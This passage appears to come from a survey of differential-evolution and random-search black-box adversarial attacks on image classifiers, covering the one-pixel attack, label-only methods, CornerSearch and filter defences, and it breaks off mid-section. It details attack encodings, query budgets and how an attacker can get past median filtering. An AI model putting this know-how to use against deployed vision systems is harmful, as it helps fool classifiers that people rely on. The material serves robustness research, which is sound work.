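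Storn and Price's benchmarks offer some support for population search. On Shekel's Foxholes, a two-dimensional plain with 25 holes, DE needed 695 evaluations and Adaptive Simulated Annealing needed 1,379, while the annealed Nelder-Mead method failed. But the holes form a regular grid, so a step that connects two of them also connects many others, and with F = 0.9, DE's steps cover almost the full distance. There is no reason to expect the weak pixels of a photograph to form a grid. Opara and Arabas also leave open whether DE works as a coordinated swarm or as a group of loosely related hill-climbers. If it is closer to the second, many independent local searches might do as well.

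Scoring a whole generation in one batch saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries, so a service that charges per image charges the same either way. Random search can use batches too, and a tester with many images can fill a batch by running one search per image.

Because DE relies only on how scores rank, any transformation that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. With the same random numbers, minimising $p$ and minimising $\log p$ produce the same trials and survivors, so the user doesn't have to choose between them. A gradient method would behave differently, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which makes it 1,000 times as large at a probability of 0.001. DE also works the same whether colours run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, provided the user rescales the starting population and bounds to match.

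This equivalence doesn't extend to the margin between the true class and the best wrong class, which can rank the same candidates in a different order. SciPy's default stopping rule also breaks it, because the rule uses the scores themselves. A service that rounds its output breaks it too, since probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.9996 become a tie at two decimal places. Ranking also ignores the size of an improvement, so a trial that lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 replaces its parent just as one that lowers it to 0.89 does.

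Dong and colleagues also value populations because they can return several different solutions. They cite work that used DE to find one-pixel adversarial examples in different parts of an image and so map its vulnerable regions. But ordinary DE doesn't reliably return different solutions. Opara and Arabas explain that on a symmetric function with two equally good minima, a population with small steps ends up entirely in one of them. A tester who wants variety has to repeat the search or add a mechanism that preserves variety. Recording every successful query also helps and takes no extra queries, but it adds little if the attack stops at its first success.

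### No guarantee of the best solution

DE can fail to find the global optimum however long it runs. Opara and Arabas cite Rudolph's sufficient condition for finding it eventually, which is that the algorithm has a non-zero chance of getting from any starting point to the neighbourhood of every other permitted point. DE does not meet this condition. If the whole population starts in the basin around one local optimum, and the basin is large enough, every trial that lands on the slopes outside it scores worse than its parent and is rejected, so the population stays there. Hu and colleagues proved this for a function they built to be deceptive.

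Suppose all candidates in a one-pixel attack have x-coordinates between 4 and 8. With F = 0.5, mutation can shift a coordinate by at most 2, so every mutant lies between 2 and 10. No mutant can reach a vulnerable pixel at x = 25 directly, and the population will move toward it only if the positions in between also improve the fitness.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea in *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis*. If all of an algorithm's candidates eventually settle, the region they can still reach becomes smaller than the permitted range, so the algorithm may never sample the part that contains the optimum. They conclude that an algorithm whose candidates all settle cannot guarantee finding the global optimum, and that the current-to-best/1 variant of DE has no such guarantee. An earlier proof that DE converges to the global optimum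 assumed an infinite population that covers the optimum from the start.

Restarting the population at regular intervals restores the guarantee, but the guarantee has little practical value, because uniform random sampling has it too and may still need far too many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, and 10,000 queries test fewer than one in a million of them. Even a converged population therefore does not prove that the model is robust.

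### Rotation and high dimension

Crossover makes DE sensitive to the choice of coordinates. It swaps individual coordinate values, so rotating the space changes which trials the algorithm can produce. For example, an attack could describe a colour by its brightness and two colour differences instead of by red, green and blue. The possible image changes would be the same, but DE would search them differently. Setting the crossover rate, CR, to 1 removes this dependence.

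Whether crossover helps depends on the function. Wang and colleagues studied it in a simplified algorithm with a single candidate made of bits. They proved that crossover reduces the expected error on a problem where every additional 1 improves the score. On a deceptive problem, where every additional 0 improves the score but the best solution is all 1s, crossover didn't always help until they adjusted its settings during the search.

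Removing crossover (CR = 1) creates a different problem when candidates have many variables. Every mutant is a weighted sum of existing candidates, and because the weights 1, F and −F add up to 1, it stays in the flat subspace spanned by the population. A population of 400 can therefore explore at most 399 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, unless repairing out-of-range values happens to move a candidate outside that subspace. Crossover removes this restriction but makes the search depend on the coordinate axes again.

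Even with crossover, a fixed budget has to cover a much larger space. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) describes the standard versions of DE and genetic algorithms as ineffective in large-scale problems, and notes that Su and colleagues avoided this by limiting the attack to one pixel. Later comparisons measure how much less effective DE becomes when an attack may change every pixel value.

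### Noisy scores

Greedy selection is also a weakness when the same image doesn't always receive the same score, as when a defence adds random noise. Suppose a parent's true score is 0.80 but a lucky query returned 0.70. A trial with a true score of 0.75 is better, yet it loses if the model returns 0.75. Standard DE never queries the parent again, so the lucky score stands until a trial beats it. Over many generations, the population fills with candidates that had favourable errors.

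In Storn and Price's benchmarks, DE solved a noisy function in 859 evaluations, against 4,812 for Adaptive Simulated Annealing. This is weak evidence that DE resists noise, because a run could succeed by chance. The function adds 30 random terms whose sum averages 15, and the target value was also 15, so a candidate 1.6 above the true minimum had roughly a one-in-six chance of passing on each evaluation. Querying parents again or averaging several outputs reduces the problem but uses more queries. A tester should at least repeat the query on the final image, because a single wrong label may be due to chance.

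### When the attacker sees only the label

When an attacker can see only the predicted label, the fitness is flat around a correctly classified image. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, point out that the label hides the subtle changes in output that guide a score-based search. DE therefore gets no guidance from its queries until it happens to find a misclassification.

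Like most label-only attacks, evolutionary methods for this setting start from an image that the model already misclassifies. A candidate's fitness is the size of its difference from the original image if the label is still wrong, and infinity otherwise. The attacker can calculate that size without the model, and queries the model only to check the label. Candidates now differ in fitness, so selection works again.

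SparseEvo, Vo and colleagues' method, applies this to attacks that change few pixels. For a targeted attack, the starting image is a photograph of the target class. For an untargeted attack, it is the original with black and white speckles added until the label changes. Each candidate is a list of bits, one per pixel, where 1 means the pixel comes from the starting image and 0 means it comes from the original. The search doesn't have to choose colours, and the candidate's length doesn't depend on how many pixels change.

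DE's arithmetic doesn't suit bits, so Vo and colleagues replaced it. SparseEvo mixes two random candidates, taking each bit from either with equal probability. It then takes the best candidate and restores every pixel where the mixture has a 0. A further random step restores a few more, so the new candidate can never change more pixels than the current best. The new candidate replaces the worst one if its fitness is better.

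In one example, SparseEvo changed a classifier's label from "traffic light" to "street sign" by altering 78 of 50,176 pixels. The one-pixel encoding, with five numbers per pixel, would have needed 390 numbers for the same change. SparseEvo also needed fewer queries than Pointwise, an older label-only method that restores pixels greedily. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, SparseEvo had a higher success rate with 1,000 queries than Pointwise had with 5,000. In targeted attacks, SparseEvo with 10,000 queries beat Pointwise with 20,000.

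*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents DevoPatch, which stays closer to DE. DevoPatch copies a rectangle from an image of another class onto the original and tries to shrink it. Four integers describe two opposite corners of the rectangle, so a candidate is even shorter than in a one-pixel attack. Mutation adds the difference between two candidates to the best one. Chen and colleagues set F to 1 because coordinates often differ by only one pixel late in the search, and halving that difference may round it to zero. Instead of crossover, they add −1, 0 or 1 to each coordinate at random.

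With ten candidates, DevoPatch succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images against a ResNet-152. The average patch covered 10% of the image in untargeted attacks and 24% in targeted ones, and both took about 1,300 queries. The search starts from patches that already produce the wrong label, so the success rate alone measures little, and patch size is the more informative result. Patch size depends on how quickly the population contracts. Raising F from 1 to 4 reduced the average untargeted patch from 10.0% to 6.9% of the image, but increased the average number of queries from 1,350 to 7,083.

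Chen and colleagues also tested score-based methods using only labels, which they converted into artificial scores. One of these methods, a random search for patches called Patch-RS, succeeded on 55% of images in untargeted attacks but only 0.1% in targeted ones. The comparison disadvantages these methods, which were designed for real scores, but it shows how much they depend on having those scores.

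*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) has since outperformed SparseEvo. It also starts from a misclassified image and restores its pixels, but uses reinforcement learning to decide how many to restore at once and in which order. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1% of the image changed (about ten pixels), its targeted attack succeeded in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for SparseEvo and none for Pointwise. Restoring large groups of pixels works early, when many changes are unnecessary, and smaller groups work better near the end. DE similarly takes smaller steps as its population contracts, but a list of bits has no distances that can shrink in the same way.

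Seeing only labels restricts an attack less in image segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel instead of to the whole picture. *SegPAR* (2026) describes a label-only attack that counts how many pixels change class and divides by the number of pixels altered. One query on a 224×224 image would return 50,176 labels, so the attack can rank two candidates even if neither changes most of the labels.

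## The one-pixel attack

When a model returns its probabilities, DE can start from the original image, as it does in the one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues at Kyushu University posted their preprint on this attack in October 2017 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2019. They credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with having already changed a label by altering a single pixel. That work used the single-pixel change only as the first step of an attack on about 30 pixels, and did not measure how often one pixel was enough.

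The limit was set at one pixel partly because a person is less likely to notice one altered pixel than a faint pattern over many. The other reason was geometric. An L∞ attack searches a small box around the image in every dimension, whereas a one-pixel attack searches much further from the image but only within thin slices of the input space. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 of these slices, one for each pixel. Each slice is a three-dimensional box of colours that contains the original image. If so small a part of the space contains errors, decision boundaries must pass close to many images.

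### Encoding and search settings

Su and colleagues used the five-number encoding with 400 candidates and at most 100 generations. A full run therefore takes 40,400 queries, including those for the starting population. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 × 256³ possible one-pixel changes, so a full run makes about one query for every 425,000 of them.

The search used the basic rand/1 mutation with F = 0.5 and no crossover, so every trial is a complete mutant and a pixel's position stays with its colour. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up on few-pixel attacks, objects that testing one simple variant reveals little about DE in general. It also points out that the fitness function does not limit how far the pixel's colour may move.

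In the first preprint, the mutation formula has a plus sign where DE has a minus:

$$x_i = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} + x_{r_3})$$

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus. With F = 0.5 and coordinates between 1 and 32, a plus would give the average first-generation mutant coordinates of 33, just outside the image. Su and colleagues print the correct minus sign in the latest version of the paper.

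"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" draws the starting positions uniformly and the starting colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. The 400 candidates in the first generation cover about 330 of the 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image. The colour distribution is so wide that about 32% of its draws fall below 0 or above 255, and the published settings don't include a rule for repairing these values. If the program clipped them, nearly a third of the starting colour values were exactly 0 or 255, which probably helped, because extreme colours change the image most.

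The fitness function differed between experiments. On the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches per image, each maximising the probability of a different wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. On ImageNet, they ran a single search per image that minimised the probability of the true class. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, they ran both kinds of attack.

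The stopping rules differed too. A targeted search on the Kaggle images ended once the target class's probability passed 90%, and an ImageNet search ended once the true class's probability fell below 5%. On the original test set, the search ended once the target class's probability exceeded that of the original class.

### Success rates

The three CIFAR-10 networks were the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16, all convolutional designs from the mid-2010s. The rates in the table are from the latest version of the preprint.

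| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, untargeted | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original test images, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test images, targeted | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

The Kaggle rates come from 500 images per network. For images the network misclassified before the attack, Su and colleagues seem to have used its prediction as the true label, so the attack counted as a success only if the pixel changed that prediction. These images are still easier to attack, because a network often has low confidence in its wrong predictions.

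The most likely causes of the much higher Kaggle rates are the images themselves and the slightly altered, retrained networks. Counting over nine searches does not explain the difference, because the same method gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% on the original test set, close to the rates from single untargeted searches. The smaller DE budget does not explain it either. In an earlier revision, Su and colleagues give this budget as 300 candidates and 50 generations, and apply it only to the targeted attacks.

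On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's prediction for 16.04% of the images. The number of images is uncertain because an earlier revision gives 150 and the latest version 105, and neither can produce exactly 16.04%, although 17 successes in 106 would. With a sample of about 105, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 24%. The wrong class that AlexNet predicted had an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as close to a uniform distribution over the 1,000 classes, which would give each class 0.1%.

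Changing more pixels raised the success rates on the Kaggle images. In the first preprint, untargeted success on AllConv rose from 73.8% with one pixel to 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five. Targeted success rose more steeply, from 23.5% to 35.5% and 42.8%. In the latest version, the untargeted rates are 86.53% for three pixels on AllConv and 86.34% for five on NiN. Because the networks differ, these two rates are not evidence that the benefit stops at three pixels.

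### Why the headline figure changed

The abstract of the first preprint gives a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47%, where confidence is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. The latest abstract gives 67.97% and 74.03%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), an early survey, repeats the figures from the first preprint.

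The success rate in each abstract is the mean over the three CIFAR-10 networks, so it changes whenever one network's rate changes. In the first preprint, the three rates were 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%. In a later revision, they were 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53%, with a mean of 68.36%. The latest version changes only NiN's rate, from 72.85% to 71.66%, which lowers the mean to 67.97%. These changes are small compared with the gap in success rates between the Kaggle images and the original test set.

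The fall in confidence is larger and harder to explain. In the first preprint, the search ran for up to 75 generations and stopped early only if the target class passed 99%, and longer searches produce more confident errors. But a lower threshold can't fully explain the fall. If nearly all the successful attacks could exceed 90%, as an average of 97.47% suggests, stopping at 90% would still leave the average near 90%. The networks or the counting method must also have changed. On the original test set, where the search stopped as soon as the label flipped, average confidence in the untargeted attacks was between 54% and 60%.

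On the original CIFAR-10 test set, altering one pixel changed the label of 23% to 35% of correctly classified images (30% on average). On AlexNet, it changed the label of about one in six ImageNet images.

### Cost

Successful attacks took an average of 16,000 evaluations on AllConv, 12,400 on NiN, 20,000 on VGG16 and 25,600 on AlexNet. With 400 candidates per generation, these averages equal 31 to 64 generations. Many later studies allow 10,000 queries per image, a limit that would have cut the average successful search short.

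These averages exclude failed searches, and the CIFAR-10 figures probably describe single targeted searches. If so, an untargeted result on a Kaggle image took far more queries than these averages. On AllConv, about 20% of targeted searches succeeded, after 16,000 evaluations on average, and the rest ran for the full 40,000, so nine searches took about 317,000 queries per image. A single untargeted search per image would have taken at most 40,400 queries and, judging by the original test set, would have found about as many vulnerable images.

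The average change to each colour value was 123 for AllConv and 158 for AlexNet, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attack is small only in the number of pixels it changes. Su and colleagues also tracked the true class's probability over the generations. It declined smoothly for some images and dropped abruptly between two generations for others, as one would expect if only parts of the search space have a slope to follow.

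### Why one pixel can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier explained adversarial examples as the result of many tiny changes, which add up because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. Su and colleagues argue that many changes may not be necessary, because their attack changes only one pixel. The size of that change weakens their argument. Moving three colour values by 123 each is a total change of 369, which would be only 0.12 per value if spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If every value had equal influence on a linear model, the two changes would have the same effect, and hardly any image would be misclassified as a result. So when the attack succeeds, either the image lies very close to a decision boundary, or the chosen pixel has far more influence than the average one.

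The results on class pairs support the first possibility. The attack got cats misclassified as dogs much more easily than as automobiles. For most pairs, it succeeded about as often in one direction as in the other, which fits a boundary that passes close to images on both sides. On average, it could get each Kaggle image misclassified as 1.5 to 2.1 other classes, depending on the network, and one picture of a dog as all nine.

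Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, examined how a change to one pixel spreads through a network's layers to its output. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Each number in the grid depends only on a small window of the input. With 3×3 filters, one altered pixel affects a 3×3 area after the first layer, 5×5 after the second and 7×7 after the third. After 16 layers, a pixel near the centre can affect the whole of a 32×32 image, and fewer layers are needed if some of them shrink the grid.

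Their propagation maps measure how strongly the change arrives. For layer $i$, a map compares the feature maps of the original and the altered image, and keeps the largest difference at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \left( FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k} \right)$$

Here $k$ indexes the layer's feature maps. As written, the formula would miss places where the altered pixel only raises the activation, but the abstract refers to absolute differences. A second version averages over the feature maps instead of taking the maximum.

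In a successful attack on a ResNet, the changed pixel's influence began as a small spot, widened from layer to layer and was strong across more than a quarter of the last feature map. Failed attacks often looked the same, though in one the influence faded almost completely before the last layer. In another it arrived at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the label did not change. In a third it also arrived strongly, but the confidence fell by only one percentage point.

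Vargas and Su also compared averages over 318 successful attacks and 682 failures. The strength was nearly the same in every layer, but the failures lay farther from the centre of the image and were spread more evenly. Propagation therefore explains how one pixel can influence the output, but not which pixels change the label. That depends on whether the change pushes the output towards a nearby decision boundary, and the maps don't show which direction the output moves.

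Their second experiment is more informative about the search. For every successful attack, they applied the same colour to a different pixel of the same image and checked whether the label still changed.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original DE attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same colour on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same colour on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

An attack on an adjacent pixel worked about seven times as often as one on a random pixel on LeNet, an older and smaller network, and ten times as often on ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spot is a receptive field, the window that a unit in the network responds to, rather than a single pixel. The success rates for adjacent pixels were similar on the two networks, at 33.1% and 31.3%, but with only two networks this may be a coincidence. The advantage of adjacent pixels over random ones helps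 explain why DE can search over positions. If neighbouring pixels had unrelated vulnerabilities, small differences between candidates would not indicate where to move. The weak spots are still small, since two thirds of the successes disappeared after a shift of one pixel.

### Newer networks and larger images

Because ordinary DE tends to settle on one weak spot, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, changed the algorithm to map all of them. The method, VrdAttack, lowers the fitness of candidates that crowd together. If $f_i$ is a candidate's ordinary fitness, $d_{ij}$ the distance in pixels between two candidates and $r$ a chosen radius, the shared fitness is

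$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{r}\right).$$

Every candidate contributes 1 to its own sum. With the radius of 4 used for CIFAR-10, two candidates that lie two pixels apart and both have a fitness of 0.9 get a shared fitness of 0.6, so an isolated candidate with a fitness of 0.7 ranks above them. Selection also changes so that parents and trials compete as one group, and the algorithm removes the half with the lower shared fitness. It always keeps the candidate with the best ordinary fitness.

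Zhao and colleagues ran VrdAttack with 200 candidates for 100 generations on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with ten separate runs of the original attack. They also tried a nearly exhaustive method that runs DE for 40 queries at each position to choose the colour, for a total of 40,960 queries per image.

| Network | Accuracy | Ten runs of the original attack | VrdAttack | Every position |
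|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| NiN | 91.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| VGG16 | 86.0% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The three searches choose positions very differently, yet their success rates are within two percentage points of each other. This is the best evidence so far that one-pixel success rates on CIFAR-10 depend on the networks rather than the strength of the search. It isn't conclusive, because all three use DE to choose colours, and 40 queries test very few of the 16.8 million colours possible at each position.

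The attack's success rate on a network still can't be predicted from its architecture alone. NiN's rate is close to the 35.2% that Su and colleagues found, but VGG16's is almost twice their 31.4%. Both studies used correctly classified images from the original test set and networks of similar accuracy, so details of training must matter a lot.

VrdAttack differed from the original attack mainly in finding more weak pixels. It found an average of 37 to 42 in each vulnerable image, about 4% of its pixels, whereas ten runs of the original attack together found between one and three. Between 61% and 67% of the vulnerable images had at least one weak pixel in the background. This qualifies Vargas and Su's finding that successful attacks cluster near the centre, because ordinary DE returns only the spot where it converges.

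The background may also explain one of the few class pairs that Su and colleagues found to be lopsided. Ships often turned into airplanes, but the reverse was rare. Zhao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry and found that the pixels that turned ships into airplanes often lay in the background. When cats turned into dogs, the pixel usually lay on the animal. Sky appeared in 60 of the 100 ship images that Zhao and colleagues inspected, but sea appeared in only 7 of 100 airplane images. A network that has learned to associate sky with airplanes would behave this way, although counting backgrounds can't prove that this is the cause.

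Weak pixels rarely carry over between networks. All three networks were vulnerable on 9.8% of the images, but only 1.2% of the weak pixels were common to all three. An attacker therefore needs to query the target network and can't rely on pixels found on another.

Larger images are harder to attack. On 500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with 800 candidates, VrdAttack succeeded on 11.7% for AlexNet and 10.7% for ResNet50. The AlexNet rate is lower than the earlier 16.04% but within its margin of error. ResNet50 was almost no more resistant to one-pixel changes than AlexNet, although it classifies 75.9% of ImageNet images correctly and AlexNet only 56.5%. Targeted attacks nearly always failed. Out of thousands of attempts among ten classes, 4 succeeded on AlexNet and 14 on ResNet50, all between closely related classes, such as two breeds of dog.

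Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, makes one-pixel attacks less successful but does not prevent them. Zhao and colleagues tested two common forms on ResNet18, using training examples with an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The one-pixel success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.0% with PGD training, which finds its examples through repeated gradient steps, and to 9.7% with TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The protection therefore extends to a kind of change that neither network was trained on. With TRADES, a successful one-pixel change in the foreground lowered the true class's probability by only 5 percentage points on average, compared with 74 for the standard network. The images that remained vulnerable must already have been almost tied between two classes.

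There is much less evidence about vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and let every patch influence every other from the first layer. The gradual widening in Vargas and Su's maps therefore doesn't describe them, and one pixel is only 1/256 of the input to its patch. Neither fact settles whether transformers are safer. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and still list transformers as a topic for future research. They also criticise the field for relying on toy benchmarks and inconsistent measures. Yet they write in their abstract that one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", which is hard to reconcile with success rates of about 11% on ImageNet and with errors on the original CIFAR-10 test set that are often barely more than 50% confident.

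### Smoothing and reduced colour depth

Filtering an image before classification can remove a one-pixel change, and a median filter does this better than an averaging filter. A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood. Suppose the nine values in a 3×3 window are 100, 102, 103, 105, 106, 108, 110, 111 and 112, and an attack raises the central pixel from 106 by 123, the average change on AllConv. The median only moves from 106 to 108, so the filter removes nearly all of the change. An averaging filter would spread the change over nine pixels, raising each by almost 14.

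Reducing the colour depth does little against a change of this size. With three bits per colour value, only eight levels remain, about 36 apart. A change of 123 still moves the value by three or four levels. The method works better against L∞ attacks, because a change of 8 moves a value to the next level only about one time in five.

Detection systems use the same filters, but classify the image before and after filtering and raise an alarm if the results differ. Su and colleagues cite two such systems, one of which combines colour reduction with smoothing and detects attacks under L0, L2 and L∞ limits. They don't expect the one-pixel attack to evade detection better than other few-pixel attacks, but they base this on those published results and did not test it themselves. They also object that a second classification slows down real-time systems, such as those in self-driving cars, and that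 the effect of filtering on ordinary accuracy is not well understood. The Kaggle results give some support to the concern about accuracy, since the attack succeeded most often on the degraded pictures in that set, some of which were blurred.

An attacker can also adapt to a filter. If the service filters every image before classifying it, DE's queries return scores for the filtered image, so the search optimises against the filter even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. Changing one pixel has very little effect on a 3×3 median, but five altered pixels in the same window are a majority of its nine values and can set the median to almost anything. The filter would therefore raise the number of pixels needed from one to about five, which DE can already search for using 25 variables.

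## Does evolution beat random search?

DE is worth using only if it finds more adversarial examples than random changes would with the same number of queries. Su and colleagues compared the two on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10. For the random search, they repeatedly picked a random pixel in each image and gave it a random colour, counting a success if any of the changes altered the label.

| Untargeted success | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
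|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

DE fooled all three networks more often than random search did, by 19 to 48 percentage points. The choice of search also changes how robust the networks look relative to each other. Random search fooled AllConv three times as often as VGG16, while DE fooled them almost equally often.

### An unclear budget

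Su and colleagues give two different budgets for the random search. They describe 100 tries per image, but also state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. The 80,000 figure doesn't match DE's settings, which allow up to 363,600 queries per image across nine targeted searches. It also can't be the random search's total for all images, because 100 tries on each of 500 images would make 50,000.

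If the random search had 100 tries, the comparison is no evidence that evolution helps, because DE could use more than 3,600 times as many queries. The starting population of a single DE search holds 400 random candidates, four times as many as the entire random search. If the random search had 80,000 tries, DE's advantage would be impressive, because on at least 48% of the VGG16 images it would have found a change that all those tries missed.

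### How often a random change succeeds

Suppose that a share $q$ of all permitted changes fool the model. One random try fails with probability $1-q$, so the probability of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

| Share of changes that work | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 20,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
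| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | 18% |

This formula suggests that random search probably had 100 tries, not 80,000. Zhao and colleagues found about 40 weak pixels in the average vulnerable CIFAR-10 image. If 5% of colours work at each weak pixel, such an image has a $q$ of about 0.2%, and 100 tries would fool the model 18% of the time. An image with only one weak pixel has a $q$ of about 0.005%, but 80,000 tries would still succeed 98% of the time. Random search with 80,000 tries should therefore have come close to DE on every network. It fell far short, so most of DE's advantage probably came from extra queries. The estimate is rough because Zhao and colleagues used other networks and cleaner images, and the 5% is a guess. But even on an image with one weak pixel, 80,000 tries would fail half the time only if fewer than 1% of colours worked there.

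Blind sampling, which ignores the scores, is enough when many changes fool the model. If 1% of changes work, a random population of 400 contains a success 98% of the time, so DE's search is rarely needed. Using the scores helps when very few changes work but the scores improve towards them from much further away. Suppose one change in a million fools the model, and the true class's probability falls steadily towards it throughout a surrounding region that covers 1% of the search space. Blind sampling needs a million tries on average, while a guided search needs about 100 to reach that region and perhaps a few hundred more to find the change. Without such a gradual fall, DE has no advantage, and it may do worse because a contracted population keeps sampling the same area.

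Blind sampling's failures are also easy to interpret. If $n$ random tries all fail, the probability $q$ that a single try succeeds is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so after 10,000 failures the bound is about 0.03%. A failed DE run gives no such bound, because each generation depends on the last.

### Searching pixel by pixel

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) used blind sampling to estimate how many pixels of an image can change its label. The algorithm picks a pixel at random, sets its colour values to a fixed size while keeping their signs, and checks the label, without needing scores. On CIFAR-10 it made 512 tries per image, half the number of pixels. The paper therefore measured how often changing one pixel was enough to change the label, although Su and colleagues write that it had no quantitative results for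 single pixels.

The results are hard to compare with DE's, however, because the altered images were not always valid. At the strongest setting, almost 80% of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pixels changed the label, but their new values were up to 100 on a scale where normal values are close to zero. With valid colours, Zhao and colleagues found that only about 4% of pixels changed the label, even in vulnerable images.

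To stay within the valid range, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan developed a greedy local search. It first tests a random tenth of the pixels, one at a time, and measures how far each lowers the true class's probability. It then makes a valid change to the five most damaging pixels and keeps those changes. Each later round tests only pixels near the previous five, and the search stops when the label changes or after 150 rounds. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being similarly vulnerable, which Vargas and Su later confirmed for one-pixel attacks.

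The local search fooled a NiN network on 97% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, but it changed 38 pixels on average. On ImageNet, it fooled the deepest network tested, a 19-layer VGG, on just under half of the images the network had classified correctly, raising its error from 46.4% to 72.1%. The high pixel counts are partly due to greedy choices, because the search never undoes a change that turns out to be unnecessary.

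An attacker can also try every pixel if only a few colours are allowed. Setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum gives eight colours. A CIFAR-10 image then has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 possible one-pixel changes, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations that successful DE searches took on average. Every query returns the probabilities of all ten classes, so trying every change once also tests all nine targeted attacks, while DE needs a separate search for each. If none of the changes works, no one-pixel attack with these colours exists.

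Those averages overstate how many queries DE needs, because most of the searches continued well past the first misclassification. When Roith and colleagues repeated the attack on AlexNet and counted queries only until the label changed, DE averaged 3,871 per success instead of 25,600, with almost the same success rate. DE may therefore need fewer queries than a sweep on images where it succeeds, but on the others the sweep needs fewer than a full DE run and is more conclusive.

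A sweep of extreme colours can miss attacks that need an intermediate colour. Extreme colours are the best choice if moving a colour value further in one direction always does more damage, but a neural network may not behave this way. The sweep also becomes impractical at two pixels, because a CIFAR-10 image has 33.5 million combinations of pixel pairs and extreme colours.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, used the sweep as the first stage of a method called CornerSearch. If one of the 8,192 changes alters the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, CornerSearch ranks the changes by how far they move the scores towards each wrong class, and by how far they move them towards any wrong class. It then combines changes from the top 100 of each list. The probability of drawing the change at rank $i$ from a list of $N$ is

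$$P(i)=\frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2},$$

so with $N=100$ the best change is 199 times as likely as the hundredth. For every number of pixels from two upwards, the method tests 1,000 combinations from each of the ten lists. A search that fails at all sizes up to 50 pixels costs almost 500,000 queries.

The table compares CornerSearch with the two other black-box attacks that Croce and Hein considered, greedy local search and the label-only Pointwise, all on NiN and CIFAR-10.

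| | Success rate | Average pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy local search | 97.3% | 38.4 | not reported |
| Pointwise, ten restarts | 100% | 4.6 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 99.6% | 2.8 | 2 |

The median was two pixels, so a single extreme-coloured pixel was enough for fewer than half of the images. This is consistent with the 32% to 35% success rate that DE achieved on NiN in other studies. Croce and Hein write that their simple sampling outperforms sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, but neither of the black-box attacks they compared it with uses a population, so the claim remains unproven for DE.

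CornerSearch scales badly to larger images. On a 224×224 photograph, the sweep alone takes 401,408 queries, and the average time per image rose from 3.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 to 953 seconds. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the method succeeded on 93% of images, changing a median of 50 pixels.

### Random search that uses the scores

Modern attacks called "random search" keep one candidate, propose a random change to it, and accept the change if the score improves. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the same scheme a (1+1) evolution strategy, with one parent and one child per generation. Because DE also uses selection, comparing it with these attacks tests whether its population and difference vectors are useful.

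Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, apply this scheme to attacks that may change up to $k$ pixels. They again use only the eight extreme colours:

```
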